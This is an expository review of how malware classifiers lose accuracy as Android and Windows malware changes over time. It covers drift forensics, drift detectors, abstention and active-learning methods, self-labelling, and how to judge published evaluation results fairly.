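Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, investigated which malware families caused the decline in performance on the Transcendent dataset. They kept only the five largest of its 177 families and trained a linear support vector machine with DREBIN's features on the first six months. They confirmed that the classifier's performance over time looked similar on the full dataset.

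For every later month they also trained an "oracle" classifier. They split the month's samples in half, added one half to the oracle's training data, and tested both classifiers on the other half. If the oracle does much better, the month contains something that the original training data lacked. Counting the extra malware the oracle catches in each family shows which families account for the difference.

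The gap between the two classifiers widened most sharply in months 25, 31 and 52. The extra malware the oracle caught came from Airpush in month 25, and from Dnotua and Airpush in months 31 and 52. The original training data included samples of Airpush but none of Dnotua. Airpush would therefore have counted as known malware under a measure of family overlap, even though the classifier was missing it.

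In a further test, adding early Dnotua samples to the original training set improved performance considerably over the whole period. Performance still dropped in places, so Dnotua was a major cause but not the only one.

They also trained a separate classifier on each family's early samples, together with goodware, and measured how many of the family's later samples it caught:

| Family | Later samples caught |
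|---|---|
| Revmob | 100% |
| Dnotua | 99% |
| Dowgin | 84% |
| Airpush | 51% |
| Kuguo | 37% |

Revmob hardly changed, since a server name remained its most informative feature throughout. Airpush's most informative features changed almost completely. Kuguo is harder to interpret, because a classifier trained on early *Dowgin* samples caught 94% of the later Kuguo samples. The early Kuguo samples may have been too few or too unusual to learn from. The family names may also separate programs that look alike to a classifier.

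Dnotua's sudden appearance could partly reflect how the dataset was collected, so this explanation may not apply to Android malware in general. Counting from the end of the training period, month 31 seems to be January 2017, which is where the apps from the second round of collection begin. Chow and colleagues report that the apps from 2014 to 2016 were sampled in mid-2017, and those from 2017 and 2018 in early 2019. Scores on LAMDA also collapsed in 2017, which makes a purely artificial cause less likely, although both datasets draw on AndroZoo.

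The analysis also covers only one simple classifier and leaves out 172 smaller families. Its method is more widely useful than the specific causes it lists, but it requires family labels for each month.

### New features and old ones

New malware often has previously unrecorded features, such as calls to a new library, and it may also use existing features in new proportions. In *Is It Overkill?* (2023), Chen, Zhang and colleagues call the first change feature-space drift and the second data-space drift, and test which matters more.

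One study compared three neural networks on about 311,000 Android apps from 2015 to 2021, a tenth of them malware. One network was trained on the first three months of data and never retrained. Another was retrained every month on the latest three months, but only with the 20,000 DREBIN features selected in early 2015. The last was retrained on the same schedule, with 20,000 features selected afresh each time.

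The first network's performance decayed, while the other two kept high and nearly identical F1 scores for seven years. Towards the end, the network with the old features was slightly ahead. Over the same period, the total number of distinct features grew from about 100,000 to 3.6 million. Only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 features still occurred in any recent app, but they were enough to keep that network's F1 score high. The result held with less training data, with 10,000 or 50,000 features, and with two other learning algorithms.

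Chen and colleagues conclude that data-space drift is the main cause of decay. But their experiment shows what a developer has to update, which isn't quite the same as what made the old classifier fail. For example, when a malicious app replaces an old library with a new one, an existing feature disappears and a new one appears. A classifier retrained on the old features can learn from the disappearance, so adding the new feature helps little, even though the library change caused both.

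The Dnotua case fits their conclusion. One of its two main features was the address of Google Tag Manager, a legitimate tracking service that also appeared in 39% of goodware. The feature's average weight on the missed Dnotua samples was 0.7 in the original classifier and 41.7 in the oracle. The feature was already in the training data, but its connection with malware was new.

The same experiment on Windows programs from 2017 and 2018 also found no benefit from new features. The fixed classifier's F1 dropped by 17% after January 2018, but part of this apparent drift came from how the data was selected, because the creators of the dataset, EMBER, had deliberately included harder malware in the 2018 files.

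### How stable a family's features are

Haque and colleagues looked for change inside families directly. They put the samples of each of LAMDA's 100 largest families in date order, cut them into ten equal groups, and compared the features of neighbouring groups using Jaccard similarity. For two sets $A$ and $B$ this is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the share of all their features that they have in common. Stability varied widely from family to family.

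The authors compared whole years for the ten long-lived families. They interpret the fairly flat curves of six families, including Airpush, as stability, and the spike around 2017–2018 in three others, including Dnotua, as drift. On Transcendent, by contrast, Airpush had changed a great deal and Dnotua very little.

Part of the disagreement may come from reading the shape of the curve instead of its height. A flat curve at a similarity of 0.2 would mean that a family replaced most of its features every year, and an upward spike would mean that two years were unusually alike. Jaccard similarity also ignores how common each feature is. The share of a family's samples containing a string can rise from 1% to 90% without changing the score, although the rise could greatly affect a classifier.

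Another analysis used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction into contributions from individual features, to list the 100 features that most influenced a classifier's verdicts each month. It then measured the Jaccard distance, $1-J$, between consecutive lists. On LAMDA the distance stayed near 0.9, which means that consecutive lists shared only about 18 features.

Each list came from just 100 test apps, and two random samples from the same month would also produce different lists. Comparing samples within a month would show how much of the distance between lists is noise. The distance is also a poor indicator of accuracy. It was high throughout 2019–2022, when classifiers did comparatively well, and it dipped sharply only once, in September 2017, during one of their worst years.

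### Goodware and the Android platform

Ordinary apps also change, because developers adopt new libraries and Android adds and removes functions. Chow and colleagues measured the effect on Transcendent with a second oracle that was given half of each month's malware but none of the goodware. It did about as well as the oracle given both, so the old goodware still represented the new goodware adequately. False positive rates on LAMDA also stayed low.

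However, this evidence comes from tests in which malware was fairly common. When malware is rare, even a small rise in false alarms sharply lowers precision.

A tester can recognise a platform change by comparing how often each feature occurs in malware and in goodware over time. If the share of apps requesting a permission rises from 10% to 40% in both classes, the cause is probably a change in Android or in how developers write apps for it. If the share rises only in malware, malware authors are more likely to be the cause.

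Measures that pool the two classes can't make this distinction. One example is the Jeffreys divergence. For a yes-or-no feature that occurs in a share $p$ of one year's apps and $q$ of another's, it equals

$$(p-q)\,\ln\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)}.$$

If the share of apps with a feature rises from 20% to 40%, the feature's divergence is about 0.20. If the share stays the same, the divergence is zero. On LAMDA, the divergence grew with the number of years between two samples and reached 7.0 between the 2014 and 2025 samples. Haque and colleagues attribute the large recent values to changes in Android functions, development practices and malware behaviour. Over the same years, malware fell from about half of the apps to 0.05%, which would raise the divergence of a sample that pools malware and benign apps even if neither class had changed.

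### Drift alarms that need no labels

The methods so far mostly need labels, which can take months to settle. Unlabelled drift detectors instead compare the features of recent files with those of earlier ones and raise an alarm if the difference is large. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, a 2026 study of EMBER2024, describes four such comparisons:

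| Measure | What it compares | Value if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between means | The average feature values of the two periods | 0 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic | The largest gap between a feature's two cumulative distributions, averaged over features | 0 |
| Wasserstein distance | How far a feature's values have to move to turn one distribution into the other, averaged over features | 0 |
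| Domain classifier | How well a new classifier can tell earlier files from later ones, as a ROC AUC | 0.5 |

The first three measures compare features one at a time, so they can miss changes in how features combine. Suppose two permissions each occur in half of all apps, always together in January and never together in February. Each permission is as common as before, so all three measures are zero, but a domain classifier could separate the two months perfectly.

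A domain classifier has the opposite weakness of detecting changes that don't affect the malware detector. If a new compiler leaves a mark in every recent program, the domain classifier's ROC AUC will be 1, even if the malware detector ignores that mark and makes no additional errors.

Mishra and Stamp (2025), in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, used clustering instead. They divided a family's samples into batches by date and sorted each consecutive pair of batches into clusters of similar files. For one file, let $a$ be the average distance to the other files in its own cluster and $b$ the average distance to the files in the nearest other cluster. The file's silhouette coefficient is

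$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

which is close to 1 when clusters are compact and far apart. A marked change in the average coefficient from one pair of batches to the next counts as drift. Classifiers that retrained only after such alarms were generally within 1% of the accuracy of those that retrained on a fixed schedule. The clustering itself ignores labels, but someone first has to know which files belong to the family.

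### Whether alarms predict lost accuracy

The EMBER2024 study tested whether drift measures give advance warning of errors. It covered the dataset's six largest families, from Upatre with about 25,000 files to Berbew with about 174,000. For every two-month window, the researchers trained a small decision tree to separate one family from benign files. They measured how much the tree's rules had changed since the previous window, and whether bigger changes were followed by a drop in accuracy in the next window.

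None of the measures tested worked for all six families. One measure, which tracks changes in feature importance, had a rank correlation with the next change in accuracy of 0.8 for Wacatac and −0.85 for Cosmu, so a rule that gave useful warnings for one family would have been wrong for the other. The strongest average correlation across families was only −0.22, and two-week windows gave even weaker results.

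Results were better when the trees distinguished between two malware families, which is a different task from detecting malware. The best measure then had an average correlation of 0.42, with values ranging from 0.09 to 0.81 across pairs of families.

These measures compare trees retrained with labels, so the study is only indirect evidence about unlabelled detectors. It used the four measures in the table as a second definition of drift and didn't report whether they predicted lost accuracy. The closest test of an unlabelled alarm used Transcendent (Barbero and colleagues' method, not their dataset), which rejects files that look unlike the training examples. In the better of two versions, its rejection rate had an average correlation of 0.23 with changes in accuracy. It did well on some pairs of families where the rule-based measure did badly.

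All of these correlations are imprecise. If the windows cover roughly the dataset's 64 weeks, each correlation is computed from about six pairs of values, and a rank correlation on six pairs has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The study is good evidence that nobody should rely on a single alarm, but it can't establish which alarm is best. An alarm is a reason to label a sample of recent files and measure recall on them.

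### Natural change and responses to detection

Malware can change for reasons unrelated to detection. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* distinguishes natural evolution, in which malware writers fix errors and add functions, from environmental evolution, in which compilers and libraries change, and from deliberate disguise. Chen and colleagues likewise separate "organic changes" from adversarial adaptation, and Kantchelian and colleagues used the term "adversarial drift" in the title of a 2013 paper.

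A company can forecast natural drift from past data, because that drift would happen whatever classifier the company used. Adversarial drift is harder to forecast because it depends partly on the classifier. Transcendent tests classifiers on malware whose writers faced the antivirus products of 2014 to 2018 and never encountered those classifiers. If a company installs one of them on millions of phones, malware writers have a reason to test against it, and the classifier's recall may fall faster than retrospective tests suggested.

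Ordinary software development and deliberate disguise are difficult to tell apart in old data because both appear as changes in features. The features behind the drift in Dnotua and Airpush include a tracking service and the addresses of app markets, which look more like ordinary development than disguise, but that is a guess about motive. Timing would provide better evidence, for example if families tended to change shortly after scanners began to detect them and families that scanners missed did not. Neither the forensic study of Transcendent nor the analyses of LAMDA made that comparison.

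### Malware written with AI

Language models could speed up both kinds of change by making programs easier to rewrite. In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, a report for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, McBroom (2026) examined 405 malware samples with some link to AI. Only 12 had appeared on computers running the company's endpoint protection. About 97% existed only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal, and most of the collection consisted of demonstrations, security tests and researchers' submissions.

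The count shows that public repositories exaggerate how much of this malware reached real targets, but not what share of all malware AI helped to write. The 405 samples include programs that only imitate an AI brand, and malware whose author used AI without leaving signs of it would be missing. The company also sees only its own customers' computers and can't count attacks that its products missed.

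Some AI-written code has reached victims. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a case from June 2026 in which the security company Huntress recovered an AI-written script that an intruder had used to map a company's network. The script was a one-off, so antivirus signatures based on earlier samples were useless against it. If such scripts became common, family overlap would become much less meaningful, because more malware would belong to no family.

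McBroom argues that AI changes how malware is written but not how it runs, so existing behavioural detection still works. This argument is less reassuring for static classifiers like DREBIN. However, the demonstrations on VirusTotal can end up in research datasets, where they would look like a new kind of malware even though users rarely encounter them.

None of this measures whether drift has sped up. Researchers could test that by training one classifier on files from before AI coding tools were common and another on recent files, sampling both periods in the same way, and comparing how quickly each classifier's recall falls over the following year.

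## Testing classifiers that are retrained or may abstain

Tests of decay leave a classifier unchanged for years, but a company would normally retrain it on newer files. Some classifiers can also abstain, which means withholding a verdict on files they are unsure about. To test such a system, a tester has to replay the whole updating process. With monthly updates, the steps are:

1. Train the first classifier on the files and labels available before the test period.
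2. Classify every file from the first month and record the verdicts.
3. Choose which of these files to label, using the classifier's output but no labels from that month.
4. Release each label only when it would have arrived in practice.
5. Retrain on all the labels that have arrived, repeat any tuning on the same data, and go on to the next month.

At the end, the tester scores the recorded verdicts against the best labels available. The score measures the updating procedure, since no single classifier produced all the verdicts.

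### The effect of instant labels

Researchers often skip the fourth step and release every label at once. *Towards more realistic evaluations* (Botacin and Gomes, 2024) singles out label delays as a problem in tests of malware classifiers. According to *ADAPT*, labels are delayed because sandboxes can't keep up with the number of files that arrive each day, and human analysts are even scarcer.

Take the earlier invented classifier, whose recall starts at 0.95 and falls by 2.75 points for every month since its training data ended. Its average recall over the first year would be:

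| Updates | Average recall |
|---|---|
| None | 0.79 |
| Monthly, with labels after three months | 0.87 |
| Monthly, with instant labels | 0.94 |

A test with instant labels would show a 15-point gain from retraining, but the company would gain only about 8. Real label delays can make an even larger difference, as the 19-point gap in Miller and colleagues' weekly retraining experiment showed.

A delay in labelling can also waste analysts' time. If a new family appears in March and its labels arrive in June, the classifier's predictions for that family may be just as uncertain in April and May. It will then keep selecting samples from that family for analysts to label.

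*On the impact of industrial delays when mitigating distribution drifts*, a study of financial systems, also accounts for the delay before a retrained model goes into use. If labels take 90 days to arrive and a release takes another 14, the newest training file is 104 days old when the classifier is deployed.

Getting labels sooner can make a method's results worse on some datasets. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), a general study of updating under drift, removing the label delay improved the method's net results on one group of data streams but made them much worse on a stream called INSECTS. Testers therefore have to run the method with realistic label delays, because no fixed correction would account for them.

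### The price of better performance

Pendlebury and colleagues compared several ways of slowing decay by their cost. They used the same two-year test of DREBIN and MaMaDroid as before, with 71,988 test apps. In some runs they labelled a fixed share of each month's apps, choosing those the classifier was least certain about, and retrained. This way of choosing is called uncertainty sampling, the most common form of active learning, in which the classifier's output determines which files people label. In other runs the classifier abstained and nobody retrained it. The last two columns give AUT for F1 over 24 months:

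| Method | Apps labelled | Apps set aside (DREBIN / MaMaDroid) | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0 | 0 | 0.577 | 0.317 |
| Abstention | 0 | 10,283 / 3,595 | 0.717 | 0.280 |
| Labelling 1% | 709 | 0 | 0.708 | 0.456 |
| Labelling 2.5% | 1,788 | 0 | 0.738 | 0.509 |
| Labelling 5% | 3,589 | 0 | 0.782 | 0.615 |
| Labelling 10% | 7,189 | 0 | 0.796 | 0.656 |
| Labelling 25% | 17,989 | 0 | 0.821 | 0.674 |
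| Labelling everything | 71,988 | 0 | 0.818 | 0.679 |

The first 709 labels give DREBIN more than half of the improvement it gets from all 71,988, and 3,589 labels give it 85%. Labels beyond about 18,000 make no difference. MaMaDroid needs more labels to get the same share of its own improvement, and it remains behind DREBIN throughout.

Miller and colleagues estimated that an average company can label 80 files a day. The 3,589 labels come to about 150 a month, or two days' work, while labelling everything would require almost 100 labels a day. These figures are for a research sample, and a company that receives ten times as many apps would need ten times as many labels to cover the same percentage.

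The experiment used labels that had already settled and released them at each monthly update, so the figures for retraining are a best case. The table also has no row for labelling randomly chosen apps, so it doesn't show how much of the labels' benefit comes from choosing uncertain apps.

DREBIN scores slightly higher with abstention (0.717) than with 709 labels (0.708), but only the second score covers every app. The first excludes the 10,283 apps, 14% of the total, on which DREBIN abstained.

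In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 apps are malware. A classifier catches 50 of them, misses 50 and raises 10 false alarms, which gives an F1 of 0.63. It then abstains on 140 apps, of which 40 are missed malware and 100 are harmless apps it had classified correctly. F1 on the remaining apps rises to 0.83, although the classifier hasn't caught any more malware. If analysts inspect the 140 apps, they find the 40 malicious ones. Until then, the 40 do as much damage as before if users can install them, and 100 harmless apps are held up if the company blocks all 140.

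Pendlebury and colleagues therefore report the number of apps set aside as a quarantine cost, next to the labelling cost. Inspecting all 10,283 of these apps would take analysts more work than the 10% labelling run, which reached an AUT of 0.796 across all apps. For MaMaDroid, abstention even lowered AUT on the apps that were still classified.

### How a classifier decides to abstain

A simple rule is to abstain when the classifier's confidence is low, but drift can make its confidence estimates unreliable. Transcend (Jordaney et al., 2017) instead compares each new file with earlier files of the class the classifier predicted. Barbero and colleagues later revised the method as Transcendent.

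The first step is a nonconformity score, which measures how poorly a file fits its predicted class. For DREBIN, the doubtful apps are those whose score $f(x)$ is close to the alarm threshold $t$. Up to a constant factor, the nonconformity score is

$$\alpha(x) = -|f(x)-t|,$$

which is highest at the threshold and falls with distance from it.

Next, the system compares this score with those of calibration files, which have known labels and played no part in training the classifier that scores them. If $S$ is the set of scores for calibration files of the predicted class, the new file's credibility is

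$$p = \frac{|\{\alpha \in S : \alpha \ge \alpha(x)\}|}{|S|}.$$

Suppose DREBIN labels an app as goodware, and only 20 of 1,000 calibration goodware apps fit the class as badly as this app does, or worse. The app's credibility is then 20/1,000, or 0.02. For an app further from the threshold, the count might be 700 and the credibility 0.70.

The last step is to choose a minimum credibility for each class. Barbero and colleagues looked for the pair of minimums that gave the highest F1 on the calibration files the system kept, while setting aside less than 15% of all calibration files. If the minimum for goodware is 0.05, the system withholds its verdict on the first app and gives one on the second.

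Transcend calibrated on every training file in turn, retraining the classifier each time without that file. On Barbero and colleagues' data this would have taken an estimated 1.9 years of processor time. One version of Transcendent holds out a single calibration set and took 11.5 hours. Another splits the training data into ten parts, trains a classifier without each part, and accepts a verdict only if most of the ten accept it. That took about 36 hours of processor time, but the ten classifiers can run in parallel.

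Barbero and colleagues also found that the original test had been too easy. It had simulated drift by joining two different datasets, and the features of the training and test malware differed far more than they do in apps that evolve naturally. They used apps from 2014 for training and calibration and tested on the next four years:

| Version | AUT without abstention | AUT on kept apps | AUT on kept apps, using the classifier's probabilities instead |
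|---|---|---|---|
| One calibration set | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Ten-part vote | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

Comparing files with a calibration set clearly worked better than relying on the classifier's probabilities. However, the system set aside an average of 26 apps a day. This was about 19% of the test apps, more than the 15% limit used in calibration. At that rate, a market with 10,000 new apps a day would have to inspect 1,900 of them.

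For the version with one calibration set, precision, recall and F1 on the quarantined apps were all zero. Barbero and colleagues conclude that DREBIN would have misclassified all of these apps. That is true of the malware, but these measures don't count harmless apps that DREBIN correctly passes. The test period has only about 20,000 malicious apps, and at 26 a day the system would have quarantined more than 38,000 apps, so at least 18,000 of those were harmless. In a similar four-year test, DREBIN raised only about 3,200 false alarms, so it would probably have classified most of the quarantined harmless apps correctly.

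With this nonconformity score, Transcendent also can't catch confident mistakes. If DREBIN confidently classifies apps from a new malware family as benign, they lie far from the threshold, and Transcendent accepts the classification.

CADE (Yang et al., 2021) measures a file's distance from known classes instead of its distance from the decision boundary. A neural network turns each file into a short list of numbers (an embedding) and learns to place files of the same class close together and files of different classes far apart. CADE then finds the distance from a new file to the centre of each class, scales it by how widely that class is spread, and uses the smallest result as the file's drift score. A new family should lie far from every centre, but Chen, Ding and Wagner found in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023) that when most of the data are benign, CADE often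 places new malware families among the benign files.

### Choosing which files to label

Active learning is the predominant response to drift in malware detection, according to *Trident* (2026). Chen, Ding and Wagner's version is the neural network HCC, which scored well in the comparison of Android datasets. Its training method, hierarchical contrastive learning, addresses CADE's weakness by treating any two malware families as somewhat alike. For two training apps whose embeddings are a distance $d$ apart, and a fixed margin $m$, the penalty is:

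| Pair of apps | Penalty | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Same malware family | $d$ | Pulls them as close together as possible |
| Two benign apps, or malware from different families | $\max(0, d-m)$ | Keeps them within $m$ of each other |
| One malicious and one benign app | $\max(0, 2m-d)$ | Pushes them at least $2m$ apart |

The training loss combines these penalties with an ordinary classification loss. The network should then place a malware family near other malware even if that family was absent from the training data.

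To choose apps for labelling, the system treats its own prediction as the true label and calculates the same kind of loss against the most similar training apps, which Chen, Ding and Wagner call the pseudo-loss. If the network predicts that an app is benign but a malicious training app lies only $0.2m$ away, that pair adds a penalty of $1.8m$ before averaging. Apps that lie between the two classes get a high pseudo-loss, and analysts label those with the highest. An app from a new malware family that lies deep among the benign apps gets a low pseudo-loss and is likely to be missed.

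Chen, Ding and Wagner tested each method month by month on APIGraph and on a new AndroZoo sample from 2019 to 2021. They compared HCC with linear support vector machines that used either uncertainty sampling or CADE's score. The average monthly F1 scores were:

| Dataset | Labels a month | Uncertainty sampling | CADE | HCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APIGraph | 50 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| APIGraph | 200 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
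| APIGraph | 400 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| AndroZoo | 50 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| AndroZoo | 200 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| AndroZoo | 400 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

"Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection" reports that HCC cuts the labelling effort on APIGraph by a factor of eight, because HCC reached an F1 of 0.89 with 50 labels a month and the best older method needed 400. This factor depends heavily on the target F1, since the linear classifier with uncertainty sampling needed only 100 labels a month to reach 0.88.

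The comparison also changes several things at once. HCC continued training from its previous weights each month, which Chen, Ding and Wagner found to be better for neural networks, while the older methods started from scratch. HCC's analysts would also have had more work, because they had to name each malicious app's family as well as label it malware. No analysts were involved in the experiment, which took the labels from later VirusTotal results and made them available immediately.

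Both datasets also contained duplicates, so labelling one app could reveal the labels of its copies in later months. *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (2024) includes the system as a case study. *ADAPT* used deduplicated versions, which reduced the number of malicious apps in the 2019–2021 data from 10,200 to 3,786. On these, a neural network retrained every month with all the true labels reached an F1 of only 0.75, whereas HCC had reached 0.80 on the original data with 50 labels a month. The two networks differ, but duplicates probably made the original test much easier.

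### Letting the classifier label its own training data

In self-labelling, or pseudo-labelling, the classifier labels new files itself and then trains on the labels it is most confident about, which avoids paying analysts and waiting for labels. However, it can confidently label a new malware family as benign, train on that mistake and become even more confident. DroidEvolver, an early system of this kind, performed well for most of a two-year test by Barbero and colleagues but deteriorated in the last four months as its own wrong labels accumulated.

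*ADAPT* tries to limit this by using a separate confidence threshold for each class. Drift affects malware more than goodware, so classifiers become less confident about malware, and a single high threshold would admit too little of it. If $\tau$ is the old threshold for a class and $\mu$ is the classifier's average confidence in that class this month, the new threshold is

$$\lambda\mu + (1-\lambda)\tau,$$

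where $\lambda$ sets how quickly it adapts. The method also trains on altered and blended copies of the files, partly to make the classifier less overconfident.

The study compared *ADAPT* with no updates and with monthly retraining on true labels. For XGBoost, the average F1 scores were:

| Dataset | No updates | *ADAPT* | Retraining on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android, 2019–2021 | 0.449 | 0.571 | 0.683 |
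| APIGraph | 0.665 | 0.732 | 0.855 |
| BODMAS (Windows) | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| EMBER (Windows) | 0.923 | 0.935 | 0.931 |
| PDF | 0.979 | 0.986 | 0.992 |

Self-labelling gave about half as much improvement as true labels on the 2019–2021 apps, and about a third as much on APIGraph. The false positive rate on APIGraph rose from 1.0% to 2.3%, which could cancel the benefit where malware is rare. The other datasets left little room for improvement. An older self-labelling method, the adaptive random forest, flagged 92% of the goodware in EMBER.

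*ADAPT* scored higher than retraining on true labels in EMBER, probably because it trained on altered and blended copies and the retrained classifier did not. The result doesn't show that its labels were better than the true ones. For the Android data, tuning also used true labels from the six months after the training year. A company with those labels could have trained on them, and the study doesn't report how well a fixed classifier trained on all 18 months would have done.

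### Retraining only when the data change

Another way to save effort is to retrain only after a drift alarm. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* tested this in 400 experiments with four learning algorithms and 20 combinations of malware families. The classifier stayed fixed in 80 experiments, was retrained at regular intervals in 80, and was retrained only after an alarm from one of three detectors in 240. The best detector learns a boundary around earlier data and tracks the ratio of files outside it to files inside. Retraining after alarms required fewer new models than regular retraining. It was much more accurate than never retraining and only slightly less accurate than regular retraining, as Mishra and Stamp had also found with their clustering alarm.

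Retraining only when an alarm sounds saves training runs, which often cost little compared with labels. The company still needs labelled recent files to retrain, and if it starts collecting them only after the alarm, the new classifier will arrive late.

These results also don't show that the alarms came at the right times. If a classifier that retrains after five alarms does almost as well as one that retrains 20 times, five evenly spaced updates might have done just as well. A fair test would compare the alarms to a regular schedule with the same number of updates. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* tests a policy that can retrain, raise an alert or restore an older model. On all five data streams with known drift points, this policy retrained less often than a simpler one before the first artificial drift, but its net results matched or beat the simpler policy's on only one stream.

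### Whether confidence scores survive drift

Abstention and active learning both depend on a score that ranks files by how likely the classifier is to be wrong. Herzog and colleagues developed AURORA, a framework for testing such scores, and applied it to ten Android classifiers and four versions of Transcendent, with 16 confidence scores in all. They used 224,965 apps from Hypercube, a dataset of Google Play apps by Chow and colleagues. Each classifier started with labelled apps from 2021 and received 400 labels a month from January 2022. The test period ran from July 2022 to December 2024.

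To test abstention, Herzog and colleagues set a new threshold each month that would have set aside an average of 400 apps a month over the previous six months. They also counted how many of each month's errors were among the 400 apps with the least certain verdicts. Random selection would have found 11.7% of them. Some of the results were:

| Classifier and confidence score | F1, all apps | F1, kept apps | Errors among the 400 least certain |
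|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD | 0.435 | 0.436 | 31% |
| HCC, class probability | 0.391 | 0.258 | 27% |
| HCC, pseudo-loss | 0.391 | 0.432 | 17% |
| DeepDrebin | 0.385 | 0.311 | 30% |
| DeepDrebin with Transcendent's ten-part method, using five parts | 0.384 | 0.454 | 27% |
| TIF | 0.383 | 0.202 | 28% |
| CADE, distance score | 0.383 | 0.425 | 18% |
| Random forest | 0.378 | 0.247 | 30% |

The random forest is close to simple periodic retraining, since it is an ordinary classifier retrained from scratch each month on all the labels so far. HCC, CADE and TIF, which is designed to learn features that stay informative over time, beat it by no more than about one point of F1. DRMD, which learns through trial and error when to classify and when to abstain, beat the random forest by almost six points. These margins are rough because the methods used different amounts of old data, and HCC didn't use its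 pseudo-loss to choose apps for labelling, although it was designed to.

Abstention lowered F1 for nine of the 16 scores. This can happen when a classifier has the least confidence on malware that it barely detects. For example, a classifier that catches 40 of 100 malicious apps and raises 40 false alarms has an F1 of 0.44. If it then abstains on 20 of the catches, 20 of the false alarms and five of the misses, F1 on the remaining apps drops to 0.35. Most of the missed malware remains because the classifier labels it harmless with high confidence.

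Some scores did not reliably identify wrong verdicts. Of the 1% of verdicts that were most confident by CADE's distance score, 16.8% were wrong, about twice the typical error rate for all apps. HCC's pseudo-loss became less reliable over time. In the first six months, it gave a misclassified app a higher uncertainty than a correctly classified one 62% of the time, but in the last six months it did so only 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

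The workload was also hard to control. The target of 400 apps a month averaged 11.7% of arrivals, but HCC's pseudo-loss set aside 16.2%, and CADE with its class probabilities set aside 23.6%.

On Hypercube, every method's F1 declined despite 400 new labels a month, typically by 0.8 to 1.6 points a month. On the older datasets, F1 stayed roughly flat or rose. With the same number of labels, DeepDrebin reached about 0.90 on Transcendent but 0.385 on Hypercube. A method's success on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a given number of labels will be enough on another. Herzog and colleagues also released correct labels immediately, which they acknowledge is a simplification, so a company might get even worse results.

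### What a comparison has to hold equal

Two updating methods are comparable only if the tester gives them the same conditions:

- Both methods classify the same files in the same order, with the same share of malware, and the tester removes duplicates for both.
- Both receive the same number of labels, with the same delay, accuracy and detail. Labels for tuning or setting thresholds count towards the total.
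- Both update equally often and may keep the same amount of old data. If one continues from its previous weights, the other should be allowed to do so too.
- Both get the same tuning effort. *ADAPT*, for example, allowed each method 200 random combinations of settings.
- If either method abstains, both set aside the same share of files, and the tester also reports results for all files, including what happens to those in quarantine.

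The comparison should include a classifier that is never updated, one that retrains on every label, and one that retrains on randomly chosen labels, using the same number as the method being tested. A complicated selection method is worthwhile only if it does better than random choice.

A company that wants to monitor its classifier also needs a random sample of labelled files, separate from those the classifier selects for labelling. The selected files are harder to classify or more unusual than most, so recall on them is a poor guide to recall on the rest. They also leave out malware that the classifier mistakes for harmless files with high confidence, which only a random sample can reveal.

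## Judging a published result

Readers of a published score can rarely rerun the test, but they can check how the researchers set it up. They can start with the sample dates, because a test can't measure how a classifier's performance decays unless the test samples are newer than the training data.

| | Question | Error that a bad answer reveals | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is everything the classifier learned from older than the test files, including the labels and any pretrained model? | Knowledge from the future | Score too high |
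| 2 | Do malware and goodware come from the same months and the same markets? | The classifier recognises an app's age or origin | Usually too high |
| 3 | What share of the test files is malware? | Precision and F1 don't apply to real use | Too high if the share is too high; recall is unaffected |
| 4 | Which files did the labelling rule leave out? | Borderline files, often the hardest, are missing | Usually too high |
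| 5 | Did the researchers choose features, settings and the alarm threshold without the test files? | Tuning to the test | Too high |
| 6 | How many malicious and benign files did they test, and how many were near-copies? | Chance, or copies of training files in the test set | Either way for chance; too high for copies |
| 7 | Did rival methods get the same files, labels and updates? | Unequal comparison | The new method's lead is usually too large |
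| 8 | Does the score cover every file and several test periods? | Hidden abstentions or a lucky period | Usually too high |

When a paper leaves a question unanswered, its other numbers sometimes contain the answer. Accuracy $a$, precision $p$ and recall $r$ together give the share of malware $\pi$ in a test set. Missed malware makes up $\pi(1-r)$ of all files and false alarms make up $\pi r(1/p-1)$. These are all the errors there are, so

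$$1-a = \pi(1-r)+\pi r\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right), \qquad \pi = \frac{1-a}{1+r/p-2r}.$$

An accuracy of 0.96, a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90 give 0.04/0.40, or 10% malware.

### How common the errors are

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, looked for ten kinds of error in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements. They found sampling bias, meaning data that don't adequately represent the real problem, at least partly present in 90% of the papers. Data snooping, in which training uses information that wouldn't be available in practice, was at least partly present in 73%. Temporal snooping, which means ignoring the dates of the data, is one of three kinds of data snooping. They didn't report a separate rate for it, so the review shows only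 that it affected at most 73% of the papers.

The reviewers picked the 30 papers as representative examples, not at random, and only six were about malware detection. The rates are therefore a poor estimate for malware papers in general. They may also be too low for the 30 papers, because the reviewers gave authors the benefit of the doubt. Arp and colleagues surveyed 135 of the papers' authors, and all 49 who replied accepted that at least one of the errors might affect their own work.

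All 30 papers had at least three of the errors, including the original DREBIN and *TESSERACT* papers, which some of the reviewers had helped to write. The number of errors does not indicate how wrong a score is. Measuring that requires repeating the test without the error. Arp and colleagues did this for DREBIN by pairing 10,000 benign Google Play apps first with malware from Chinese markets and then with malware from Google Play. Recall fell from 96% to 85%, while accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. When the malware came from Chinese markets, the address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs of a benign app.

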